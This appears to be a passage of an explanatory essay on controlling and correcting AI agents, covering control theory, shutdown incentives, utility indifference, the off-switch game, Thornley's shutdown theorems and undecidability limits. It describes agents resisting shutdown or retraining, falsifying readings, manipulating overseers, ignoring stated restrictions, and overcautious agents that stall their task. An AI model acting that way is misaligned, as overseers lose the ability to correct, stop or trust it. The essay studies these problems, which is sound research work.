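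Cheng and colleagues also proved how many samples such a test needs. Sort the possible outputs into N classes, and ignore any class with a probability below p. To see every remaining class at least once with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

samples. For ten levels of formality, with p and δ both 0.05, this comes to 104. For just two classes, safe and unsafe, where the unsafe one turns up once in a million outputs, it comes to about 3.7 million. The guarantee also covers only the mix of prompts, the openings and the scoring method that the tester chose. As with ordinary safety tests, it may not extend to the dangerous cases.

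Steering a model is also different from having authority over it. If a short prompt can make a model produce anything, a malicious user can steer it as easily as its overseer can. Li and colleagues use a definition of controllability that includes signals for interrupting and overriding an agent, which is closer to what an overseer needs. When they gave agents risky tasks with explicit restrictions, the agents often acknowledged a restriction and then kept working towards the forbidden result.

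### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Kalman's condition concerns the directions in which a controller can push a system. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, studied how many different responses a controller needs, and published his law of requisite variety in 1956.

Imagine a table with a row for each disturbance that might hit a system, a column for each response available to the regulator, and the resulting outcome in each cell. The law's condition is that no outcome appears twice in the same column, which means that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes.

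Suppose there are 64 disturbances and 8 responses. The regulator sees the disturbance and then picks a response. It will always have to use at least one response for 8 or more disturbances, because 64/8 = 8. By the condition, those disturbances lead to at least 8 different outcomes, so the regulator can't narrow the outcomes to fewer than 8. It would need 64 responses to hold the outcome constant.

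Heylighen and Joslyn, in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, write the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, measured as logarithms. In the example they are 3, 6 and 3 bits. The last term, K, is buffering, the variety that something absorbs passively. Thick walls, for example, keep a house at a steady temperature without anyone adjusting the heating.

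*Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) generalises the law into a stronger claim, that an efficient controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls. If so, people would have little hope of controlling a superhuman agent. But Heylighen and Joslyn give a counterexample to the simple version of this claim. A bacterium has only two actions, moving randomly at a higher or lower rate, and these are normally enough to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment.

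An off switch shows why the stronger conclusion doesn't follow. If the switch works, the "halt" column contains the same outcome, a stopped agent, in all 64 rows, so the condition fails and a single response deals with every disturbance. But a stopped agent does no useful work. To get that work safely, the overseer has to treat good and bad plans differently, and then the number of responses matters.

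An overseer's control is also limited by how much information the overseer can handle. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) quotes Ashby's remark that a system's capacity as a regulator "cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for variety". Suppose a manager reads an agent's report once a day and sends back one of 8 instructions, which is 3 bits of information. If the agent makes 1,000 independent choices a day, each among 64 options, those choices amount to 6,000 bits. The manager can set a general direction but can't determine the individual choices.

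*The CASE Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies that use AI agents. It cites earlier work arguing that occasional audits can't be enough for a fleet of agents that choose their own paths. It favors having machines handle most of the variety while people set the boundaries and remain responsible for the results. People then have less to handle, but they also depend on the supervising machines. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret what it does, intervene and override it, so formal responsibility alone isn't enough.

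Having enough responses doesn't guarantee control either. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) points out that the responses must also work at the right scale. For example, an overseer with a thousand ways to correct single sentences may still have no way to correct a report in which every sentence is true but the overall picture is false.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Taken literally, the title would mean another serious problem for overseers, who can't fully model an agent that thinks of things they don't.

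The theorem itself is much weaker. A system is in some state S, a regulator chooses a response R, and together they determine an outcome Z. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, that is, it minimises the entropy H(Z). As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains, the theorem shows that the simplest of these regulators choose their response by a fixed rule, R = h(S), without randomness. Conant and Ashby count this rule as a model of the system, so in their sense the rule "if the room is cold, turn on the heating; otherwise, turn it off" is a model of the room.

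Virgo, Biehl and colleagues note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that the theorem therefore covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. The rule can also be trivial. If one response works equally well in every state, the simplest regulator always gives that response and needs no information about the system. The theorem's measure of success, low entropy, also rewards predictable outcomes whether or not they are good, so a regulator that reliably blows up the boiler gets the best possible score of zero. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the theorem's original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

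People have nevertheless used the theorem to support much larger claims. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes an argument that a machine able to regulate its surroundings must contain a model of them, and that such a model is enough for some kind of experience. As the paper replies, a thermostat contains such a model, and nobody thinks it is conscious.

Other results show that a regulator needs something closer to a real model, but they rest on stronger assumptions. Wentworth showed that an information bottleneck can force a regulator to build one. If the regulator must compress its observations into a limited memory before it learns which of many tasks it faces, its best option is to store what it knows about the system's state. Under the internal model principle in control theory, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates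 them. For example, a cruise control that holds the exact speed on any steady slope must keep a running total of its past errors, because a steady slope is a constant disturbance.

Virgo and colleagues proved a more general theorem by weakening what counts as a model. They start with a set of acceptable combined states of an agent and its environment, such as every state in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if some of these states form a subset that the agent and environment never leave once in it. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief about the environment that updates consistently as new sensor readings arrive. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the belief may be as uninformative as "the environment is in one of its possible states".

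An overseer needs signs they can read and responses that work when those signs appear. None of these theorems shows that the overseer must be able to simulate a superhuman agent. They also don't settle whether such an agent would provide reliable signs.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

A thermostat's owner chooses the temperature, and the theory starts from there. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, include the choice of goal in their definition. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody is in control of the sunrise, since it happens anyway, and nobody is in control of winning a fair lottery. The definition has four aspects:

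- **Goals.** Whoever is in control must be able to set goals, and to change or abandon them when they fail.
- **A control loop.** They need a system that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, over and over.
- **Requisite variety.** The system must have enough capacity to deal with disturbances. Chin and colleagues separate what it can do from what it will actually do. A powerful heater doesn't help if its settings never let it run at full power.
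- **Goal alignment.** The parts of the system, including any people or AI agents with goals of their own, must not work against the overall goal.

The main example is a delivery company. It doesn't steer its trucks, but it is in control of its deliveries if it can set routes, offer bonuses and find another way to send parcels when a road closes. Strict rules keep the drivers working toward the company's purposes, but leave them fewer ways to respond to the unexpected.

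By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts. Conversely, a city that can't stop the agent running its waterworks still controls its water supply if it can bypass the agent and pump clean water by hand. Control is always a matter of degree, because no system can counteract every possible disturbance.

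This usefully corrects the idea that people must direct everything an AI system does. But the delivery company can check whether its parcels arrived and the city can test its water, while a government following an AI system's thirty-year economic plan has no comparable test. Chin and colleagues also let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as plausible and reliable, so people who lowered their expectations year after year, perhaps on the advice of AI systems, might count as being in control throughout. The paper also relies on Conant and Ashby's theorem for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment. Having such a model is sensible for most decisions, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is necessary.

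### Can full control also be safe?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that full control of advanced AI is impossible. His paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car responds when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What it goes by |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway | The literal command |
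| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder | The command and common sense |
| Aligned | Pulls in at the next rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a toilet | Its idea of what the passenger wants |
| Delegated | Drives to a gym without waiting for a command, because the passenger would benefit from a workout | Its own judgement of what is good for the passenger |

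Yampolskiy claims that no option gives people both control and safety. People who keep control may give contradictory or malicious orders, while letting the AI system decide may keep them safe but means they are no longer in charge. He is mainly concerned with a self-improving superintelligence, for which he considers anything less than complete safety inadequate.

Part of this is true of any powerful tool. A driver with full control of an ordinary car can drive it into a wall, so full control and complete safety were incompatible long before AI. The argument doesn't rule out a compromise in which the car uses its own judgement about where to stop and the passenger can always cancel the trip. The passenger could still make a bad decision, but a limited one. It also seems wrong to dismiss partial safety when the stakes are existential, since cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to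 1% would be an enormous improvement.

Yampolskiy quotes several people who disagree with him. Yudkowsky wrote that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. The AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter thought it might be nearly impossible to control a much more intelligent system that is trying to escape, but pointed out that its designers choose its goals. Another researcher, Tobias Baumann, put the chance of aligning advanced AI with its operators at about 90%, or 80% after allowing for other people's views. Christiano argued that early failures are weak evidence that the problem can't be solved, since researchers usually solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible. His warnings in November 2026 are compatible with this, because they concern what developers will manage in the next few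 years rather than what is possible in principle.

Yampolskiy replies that none of the optimists has offered a proof, though he also found no rigorous proof of the opposite view in earlier work. He argues separately from limits on what anyone can compute about a program. The four kinds of control show that people have to decide how much judgement to hand over, but not that every way of dividing it is unsafe.

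In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) suggests a lower standard. An agent has bounded alignment if its behaviour is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily ideal, to almost everyone it affects. Minai thinks people should expect no more of general AI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. Even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need autonomy, creativity and continual learning to be useful, and these qualities would also allow it to deceive and disobey. Usefulness therefore requires giving up some obedience and reliability.

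Minai's examples show that a useful agent would be able to deceive people, but not that it would want to. A good nurse could also deceive patients. The comparison with people is also weak because of scale. If a million copies of an agent each make 1,000 decisions a day and 99.999% of them are acceptable, there are still 10,000 unacceptable decisions every day. If the copies share a flaw, many of those might happen at once, which is much less likely with a million separate people.

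### When the system responds to its controller

The theorems of Kalman, Ashby, and Conant and Ashby assume that the controlled system reacts to inputs by a fixed rule. They don't account for a system that models its controller and tries to influence what the controller sees or does, as a superhuman agent might.

Suppose the cart has its own motor, which adds w(k) to its velocity:

velocity(k+1) = velocity(k) + u(k) + w(k)

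If the motor can detect each push and set w(k) = −u(k), the cart never speeds up or slows down, however hard the controller pushes. A and B are unchanged, so the cart still passes Kalman's test. Observability fails in a similar way if the cart's software can alter the position readings.

In Ashby's example, the regulator could hold the outcomes to 8 because it saw the disturbance before choosing a response. An overseer does worse if the agent creates the disturbance and can predict the response. Each response's column contains 64 different outcomes, so the agent can pick the outcome it prefers from the column for the predicted response.

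Chong, a control engineer whom Yampolskiy quotes, called the AI control problem one of "controlling controllers" and thought it was not so different in principle from textbook problems. Engineers have theories for systems that push back, called robust control and differential games. For instance, if the cart's motor is only half as strong as the controller's push, the controller can keep the cart close to a chosen position. But this calculation requires a known limit on what the opponent can do. A superhuman agent may have options that its overseers have never thought of, including disabling one of their 8 responses or persuading them that a bad outcome is a good one. Chin and colleagues leave such strategic situations to further work. Without a known limit, an overseer can't count on overpowering the agent, so it has more reason to want an agent that doesn't resist.

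## Whether a capable agent will accept correction

Alignment researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct it, even when its own goals give it reasons to resist. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four minimum conditions:

1. The agent tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
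3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes itself and builds other systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

An agent running a city's waterworks could halt whenever an engineer ordered it to and still not be corrigible. It might falsify the water readings so that engineers saw no reason to stop it, or write new pump software that kept running after the agent stopped.

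Soares and colleagues think that penalising such behaviour is a poor remedy. If an agent gains from misleading its programmers and loses points for anything that meets the definition of deception, it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition doesn't cover. Even if it never finds one, the programmers have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them. The paper compares this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. Soares and colleagues instead aim for an agent that has nothing to gain from resisting correction, and they start with the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. Nobody expects real agents to have such a button, but the main difficulties already appear in this small model.

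### Why an agent would resist shutdown

An agent can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's short version, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Bostrom named the general idea instrumental convergence: some subgoals, such as self-preservation, help with so many final goals that very different agents are likely to pursue them.

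The same reasoning applies to retraining. Suppose an agent wants to keep water cheap, and its engineers want to retrain it to keep water pure. The agent judges the change by its present goal and finds it bad, because water will cost more afterwards. It may understand that the engineers always wanted pure water, but this gives it no reason to cooperate unless its goals already include doing what the engineers want.

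Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun have objected that people who worry about power-seeking machines are projecting human drives onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, answered with a mathematical model. Their agent operates in a Markov decision process, which is a set of states with rules for how actions lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows the best possible plan for collecting reward. The power of a state s measures how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

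POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward at s, V*(s) is the largest total reward available from s onwards, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, near 1 for a patient agent. Suppose rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, then has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the general theorem that if the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much power under most reward functions.

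An agent that maximises its long-run average reward tends to avoid shutdown. Suppose it will end up permanently in one of four states, either shutdown or one of three rooms. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under the other 18, or three-quarters of the assignments. Turner and colleagues proved a weaker bound, that the agent avoids shutdown under at least half. They took each reward function that makes shutdown best and swapped the rewards for shutdown and a room, which makes the room best instead. Turner and Tadepalli then proved the three-quarters figure for an example of this size in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They suggest that in Pac-Man, which has a vast number of possible end states, perhaps only one reward function in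 a million would make immediate death the best choice.

The theorem doesn't assume any human-like drives, so it answers the objection that people are projecting their own drives onto machines. But it covers only agents that act optimally in a finite environment they can fully observe, and the shutdown result also requires an agent that doesn't discount the future. The biggest limitation is that "most reward functions" gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards, and developers don't choose a reward function that way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, although they add that it may be hard to find a reward function without bad incentives. They also say they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power.

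Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) tried to extend the argument to trained agents. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the right behaviour in the situations the agent met during training. Shuffling the rewards of unfamiliar states then gives the same kind of result as the original argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the assumption implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. He adds that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that self-preservation can conflict with some of them.

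These are good objections to treating resistance as nearly inevitable. As with the general argument about training, it matters which goals training produces, and the theorems don't cover that. In tests reviewed by Thorstad, some current models kept working after a notice of imminent shutdown, though clearer instructions removed most or all of this behaviour, and none of the tests involved a catastrophe.

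### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent system could take control of the explosives or of the person. Armstrong instead proposed changing what the system values, so that it has nothing to gain by interfering.

Soares and colleagues worked this out for the shutdown button. They start with two utility functions, which assign a value to each outcome. U_N covers normal work, and U_S rewards the agent for shutting down. The agent acts, sees whether somebody has pressed the button, then acts again. It is difficult to decide how much to reward shutdown. Suppose normal work is worth 100, shutdown is worth 20, and there is an even chance of a press. The agent expects 60, so it would gain 40 by making sure that nobody presses the button.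 If shutdown is worth 200 instead, the agent expects 150 and would gain 50 by making sure that somebody does press it, perhaps by doing something alarming to frighten people.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson accept a high reward for shutdown and propose making shutdown the agent's goal. If the agent gains access to its off switch, it will press it, so an escape would end in shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson consider the risk of manipulation less serious than Soares and colleagues do, but an agent without access to the switch would still have a reason to do whatever gets people to press it.

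Utility indifference avoids both incentives by adding a correction term f:

- U = U_N if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S + f(a) if somebody presses it
- f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here a is the agent's first action and E is the expected value. In the example where shutdown is worth 20, f is 100 − 20 = 80, so shutdown is now worth 100, the same as carrying on. If good luck raises the value of normal work to 500, f rises to 480. The agent won't give up even a little value to make a press more or less likely. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent can't change f, so it does best by maximising U_S, which means shutting down.

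Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that a naive version of this compensation can leave the agent with a reason to avoid reaching the point where the button can be pressed. This version gives the agent only the utility it expects once it has reached that point. The version in *Corrigibility* fixes this problem but has other faults.

One problem is that the agent has no reason to make the other machines it programs obey the shutdown button. The correction term f cancels U_S, the utility function that rewards shutdown, so the agent chooses its first action solely by the value of normal work if nobody presses the button. Suppose it is writing software for cranes on a building site, and making the cranes obey the button would reduce that value by 0.01. If it leaves this feature out, a press would stop the agent but not the cranes, which would lower U_S by a million.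 The agent still leaves it out, because f adds the million back. The agent could also create successors that lack the shutdown behaviour, for the same reason.

The other fault is what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The correction term depends on how well the agent expects to do if the button is not pressed, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10 and builds it, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

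A robot that shuts itself down after losing a coin toss would do little harm. But the same reasoning would lead an agent to take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down unless it wins. If it can't reach the shutdown button, it might commit itself to doing damage after bad news so that people press the button.

According to *Human Control* (2023), a later method called causal indifference fixes part of this problem. It removes the agent's incentive to influence the instruction, but still gives it a reason to be ready for a shutdown instruction and to avoid building helpers that would ignore one. The programmers still have to define shutdown, and Soares and colleagues doubt that this is easy. For example, an agent running a building site shouldn't cut the power while a crane is holding a steel beam over the street. But if it is told to make the site safe first, it has to stay active, perhaps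 for days, and decide for itself what counts as safe.

Correction also includes amending an agent's goals, not just shutting it down. An agent that learns its goals from human amendments has an incentive to persuade people to make amendments that suit it, as *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) points out. For instance, an agent that can't exceed a spending limit may try to talk its overseers into raising it.

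### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a robot that wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is, so the human's decision to press the off switch gives it useful information. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and let the human decide, or switch itself off, which is worth 0 to both of them.

Suppose the robot is considering an action that it thinks is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If it acts at once, the expected value is

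0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If it asks a human who always decides correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Now suppose that the human errs at rate e, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one with that probability. Asking is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 when e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. The robot should therefore leave the decision even to a fairly poor judge, but not to one who chooses at random.

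If better information makes the robot 95% sure the action is good, the human's permissible error rate falls by almost four-fifths, even though the gains and losses are the same.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking | Asking pays up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 − 13e | e = 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | e = 0.095 |

As the robot's confidence approaches certainty, the permissible error rate approaches zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version: a robot that is certain what the human wants has no reason to bypass her only if she never errs. With a normally distributed belief about the action's value, the incentive to ask is

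σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, E[π′] is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive grows stronger as the robot becomes more uncertain and as the human's judgement improves.

A widening capability gap weakens this incentive because the agent becomes more confident as it learns more about its situation, and its overseers make more mistakes as its proposals become harder to judge. By its own reasoning, the agent is then right to stop asking them, just as a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school shouldn't offer the child an off switch. This is fine when the agent does know better, but people most need the off switch when the agent is confident and wrong.

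The possibility of a disaster can offset some of this. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01. The robot is surer than before that the action is good, but asking the human is still better than acting if the human's error rate is below about 0.34, because the bad outcome is so much worse. Thorstad makes a similar point. If people urgently ask an agent to stop, it should take this as evidence of a danger it has missed, and may then prefer shutdown. But this depends on the agent believing that people might know something it doesn't. A superhuman agent could have good evidence that when its overseers try to stop it, they have usually misunderstood the plan.

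The robot must also be uncertain about the right thing. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction and knows that it has more to learn about what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist people who tried to stop it drugging them, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the wider framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns human preferences by observing people. Carey's paper and *Human Control* raise a similar worry about this framework. If the programmers make a mistake in how the robot learns, it may no longer treat their corrections as corrections.

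Making the robot more uncertain doesn't solve this on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes a robot defer more but achieve less, and that this loss grows with the number of actions available to it. Their robot also has only one source of information, the person at the switch. If it had others, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

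### Thornley's theorems and same-length preferences

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which preferences would make an agent leave its shutdown button alone. He wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In his model the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely.

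The first of Thornley's three theorems, as Thorstad sets it out, assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. The agent also prefers a higher chance of a better result, doesn't mind swapping one result for another it considers equally good, and plans by working backwards from its own later choices. It also cares about tampering with the button only for the results. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

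An agent could still leave the button alone if it considered both outcomes equally good, but a useful agent will rarely be indifferent. Suppose it is indifferent between shutting down now and finishing a report worth 10. If it can tell a better report from a worse one, it will prefer finishing a report worth 11 to shutting down, which gives it a reason to prevent the shutdown. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Thornley's theorems reveal a trade-off of this kind. Being able to tell better options from worse ones makes an agent useful but can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. Patience can strengthen that incentive too, because a patient agent will accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and disabling the button may require such a loss.

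Thorstad accepts the proof but not the assumption that agents are indifferent to tampering. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but would rather drop it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working in general, yet prefer to stop once asked. Thornley replies that it would be hard to train a dependable aversion to manipulating the shutdown button. Thorstad thinks this matters only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe despite emphatic requests to stop.

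Thorstad seems right that the theorem doesn't show that most trained agents would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. But the dog's owner can see whether it has dropped what it was holding, while the overseers of a superhuman agent may not be able to tell a real aversion to tampering from good behaviour that lasts only while they are watching. They therefore have reason to want a design that doesn't depend on that aversion.

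Thornley's own proposal drops another common assumption, that an agent can compare any two outcomes. People often can't. Someone torn between careers in law and music may remain torn if the law firm offers another £500 a year, even though she would prefer the higher salary at the same firm. She has no preference between the two careers, but she doesn't consider them equally good either, because then the extra £500 would decide it.

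Thornley suggests training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A POST agent prefers a good two-hour trajectory to a bad two-hour one, and a good five-hour trajectory to a bad five-hour one, but has no preference between a two-hour trajectory and a five-hour one, however good either is. Making the longer trajectory better doesn't make the agent prefer it, so the earlier problem with the report doesn't arise. Thornley hopes that such an agent will work well for as long as it runs and won't give up anything to run longer.

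Thorstad describes experiments from 2026 by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues, who trained simple agents in gridworlds, small mazes in which an agent collects coins. An agent could also step on a button that delayed its shutdown. Its reward was lower for repeatedly choosing the same trajectory length, which encouraged it to vary. They measured two things:

- Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths the agent chooses. With two possible lengths it is highest, at 1 bit, when the agent chooses each half the time.
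- Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a trajectory of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both, which shows that training can produce the behaviour in a simple setting. Choosing at random between lengths is taken as a sign that the agent has no preference between them. A neutral agent still presses the delay button half the time when it gives up nothing by doing so. The proposal depends on the agent not giving anything up to delay shutdown, and results from a small maze are weak evidence about what a superhuman agent would do when a lot is at stake.

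Thorstad's main objection is that POST makes agents perform worse, a loss he calls a safety tax. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in two steps, or delay shutdown and collect 1,000 in five. An ordinary agent takes the 1,000, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects about 500 on average. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because it does as well as possible at whichever length it chooses. Longer trajectories are often better, and a POST agent ignores this. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown, which Thorstad thinks nobody has shown. POST also addresses only shutdown, so an agent with no preference for running longer could still deceive its overseers about the quality of its work.

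Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, combine this approach with the off-switch game. Their agent can block a shutdown, cause one or defer to the human. They argue that safety requires an agent that is uncertain about human preferences, leaves some pairs of options unranked, and has some values that no amount of a lesser value can outweigh.

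### Ranked safety values

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes such a ranking the centre of his proposal in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). He replaces the single reward with five separate ones, in order of priority:

1. deferring to human instructions
2. keeping the off switch available
3. telling the truth
4. having little impact on the world beyond the task
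5. doing the task

The weights are far enough apart that no combined gain in the lower values can outweigh a loss in a higher one. For example, if the task is worth at most 1 point and the smallest act of disobedience loses 100 points, no success at the task can justify disobeying. Nayebi proves that an agent with these values is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where the human and the agent may each know things that the other doesn't. He extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. If the agent has learned each value with only a small error and plans almost optimally, he also proves an upper limit on the probability that it will violate any of the safety values.

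This avoids a weakness of the original off-switch game. The agent doesn't defer only to learn what people want, so it should keep deferring even when it is confident that they are mistaken. It also values keeping the switch available for its own sake, whereas under utility indifference the agent wouldn't give up even 0.01 units of utility to keep it.

However, the ranking is only as good as the measure of each value. Each measure is a proxy objective, so an agent that optimises hard may find the rare situations in which the measure is badly wrong, even if its average error is small. The proof's limit on violations is therefore useful only if developers can show that the errors stay small in every situation the agent might reach. To show this, they would need to judge deference and honesty correctly in situations they may not understand.

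Strict priority can also make an agent overcautious. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent required to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. If the waterworks agent can always make its off switch slightly more reliable, and reliability always comes before water, it may never supply any water. Its designers could tell it to ignore risks to the switch below one in a million, but they would then have to trust its estimate of the risk.

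## What can be proved about a system before it runs

Overseers who can't judge a system's behaviour might still rely on a mathematical proof about the system. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of a sorting algorithm, which programmers trust because they can prove that it puts every possible list in order, not because it has sorted many lists correctly. A similar proof that an agent never does serious harm would hold in the first dangerous situation as well as in tests, and the agent couldn't get around it by behaving well only when watched.

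Computer scientists have known since 1936 that no general method can supply such proofs for every program. Some researchers conclude from this that nobody could verify or control a superintelligent system, but that conclusion also depends on which programs people need to judge.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find a method that takes any program and any input and correctly determines, in finite time, whether the program would stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no such method exists.

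Suppose a program called D could always correctly predict whether a given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, G, which takes the code of any program and uses D to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. G loops for ever if D's answer is "stops", and stops if D's answer is "runs for ever". When G receives its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong.

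If a program eventually stops, running it for long enough will show that. But a program that is still running after a year may stop tomorrow or never.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property that depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

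*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) includes a short proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a program doubles every number it is given. To find out whether some program x stops on an input w, one can write a new program that runs x on w, ignores the result, and then doubles its own input. The new program doubles every number if x stops on w, and never answers if x doesn't. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program doubles numbers would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

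The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself. Anyone can count a program's instructions, or check whether one of them deletes a file, without predicting what the program will do.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. In their definition, people can contain a superintelligent machine if some control strategy blocks it whenever its program R, given the state of the world D, would harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always predicts harm correctly. The proof that no such procedure exists is short:

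1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so its computation can't hurt anyone.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm is harmful if T stops on I, and safe if T runs for ever.
4. A procedure that could always tell whether HaltHarm is harmful would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The argument assumes that the machine can simulate any other program and can do at least one harmful thing. Both assumptions are reasonable for an agent that can write and run code. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version of the paper in 2021.

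*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. There is none below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any feasible test, but certifying it would mean proving the conjecture. A program that opens the safe on finding a counterexample to the Riemann Hypothesis was in the same position until November 2026, when a proof of the hypothesis showed that the program would never open the safe. The theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but people may still find a proof for a particular one.

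### What a gatekeeper can confirm

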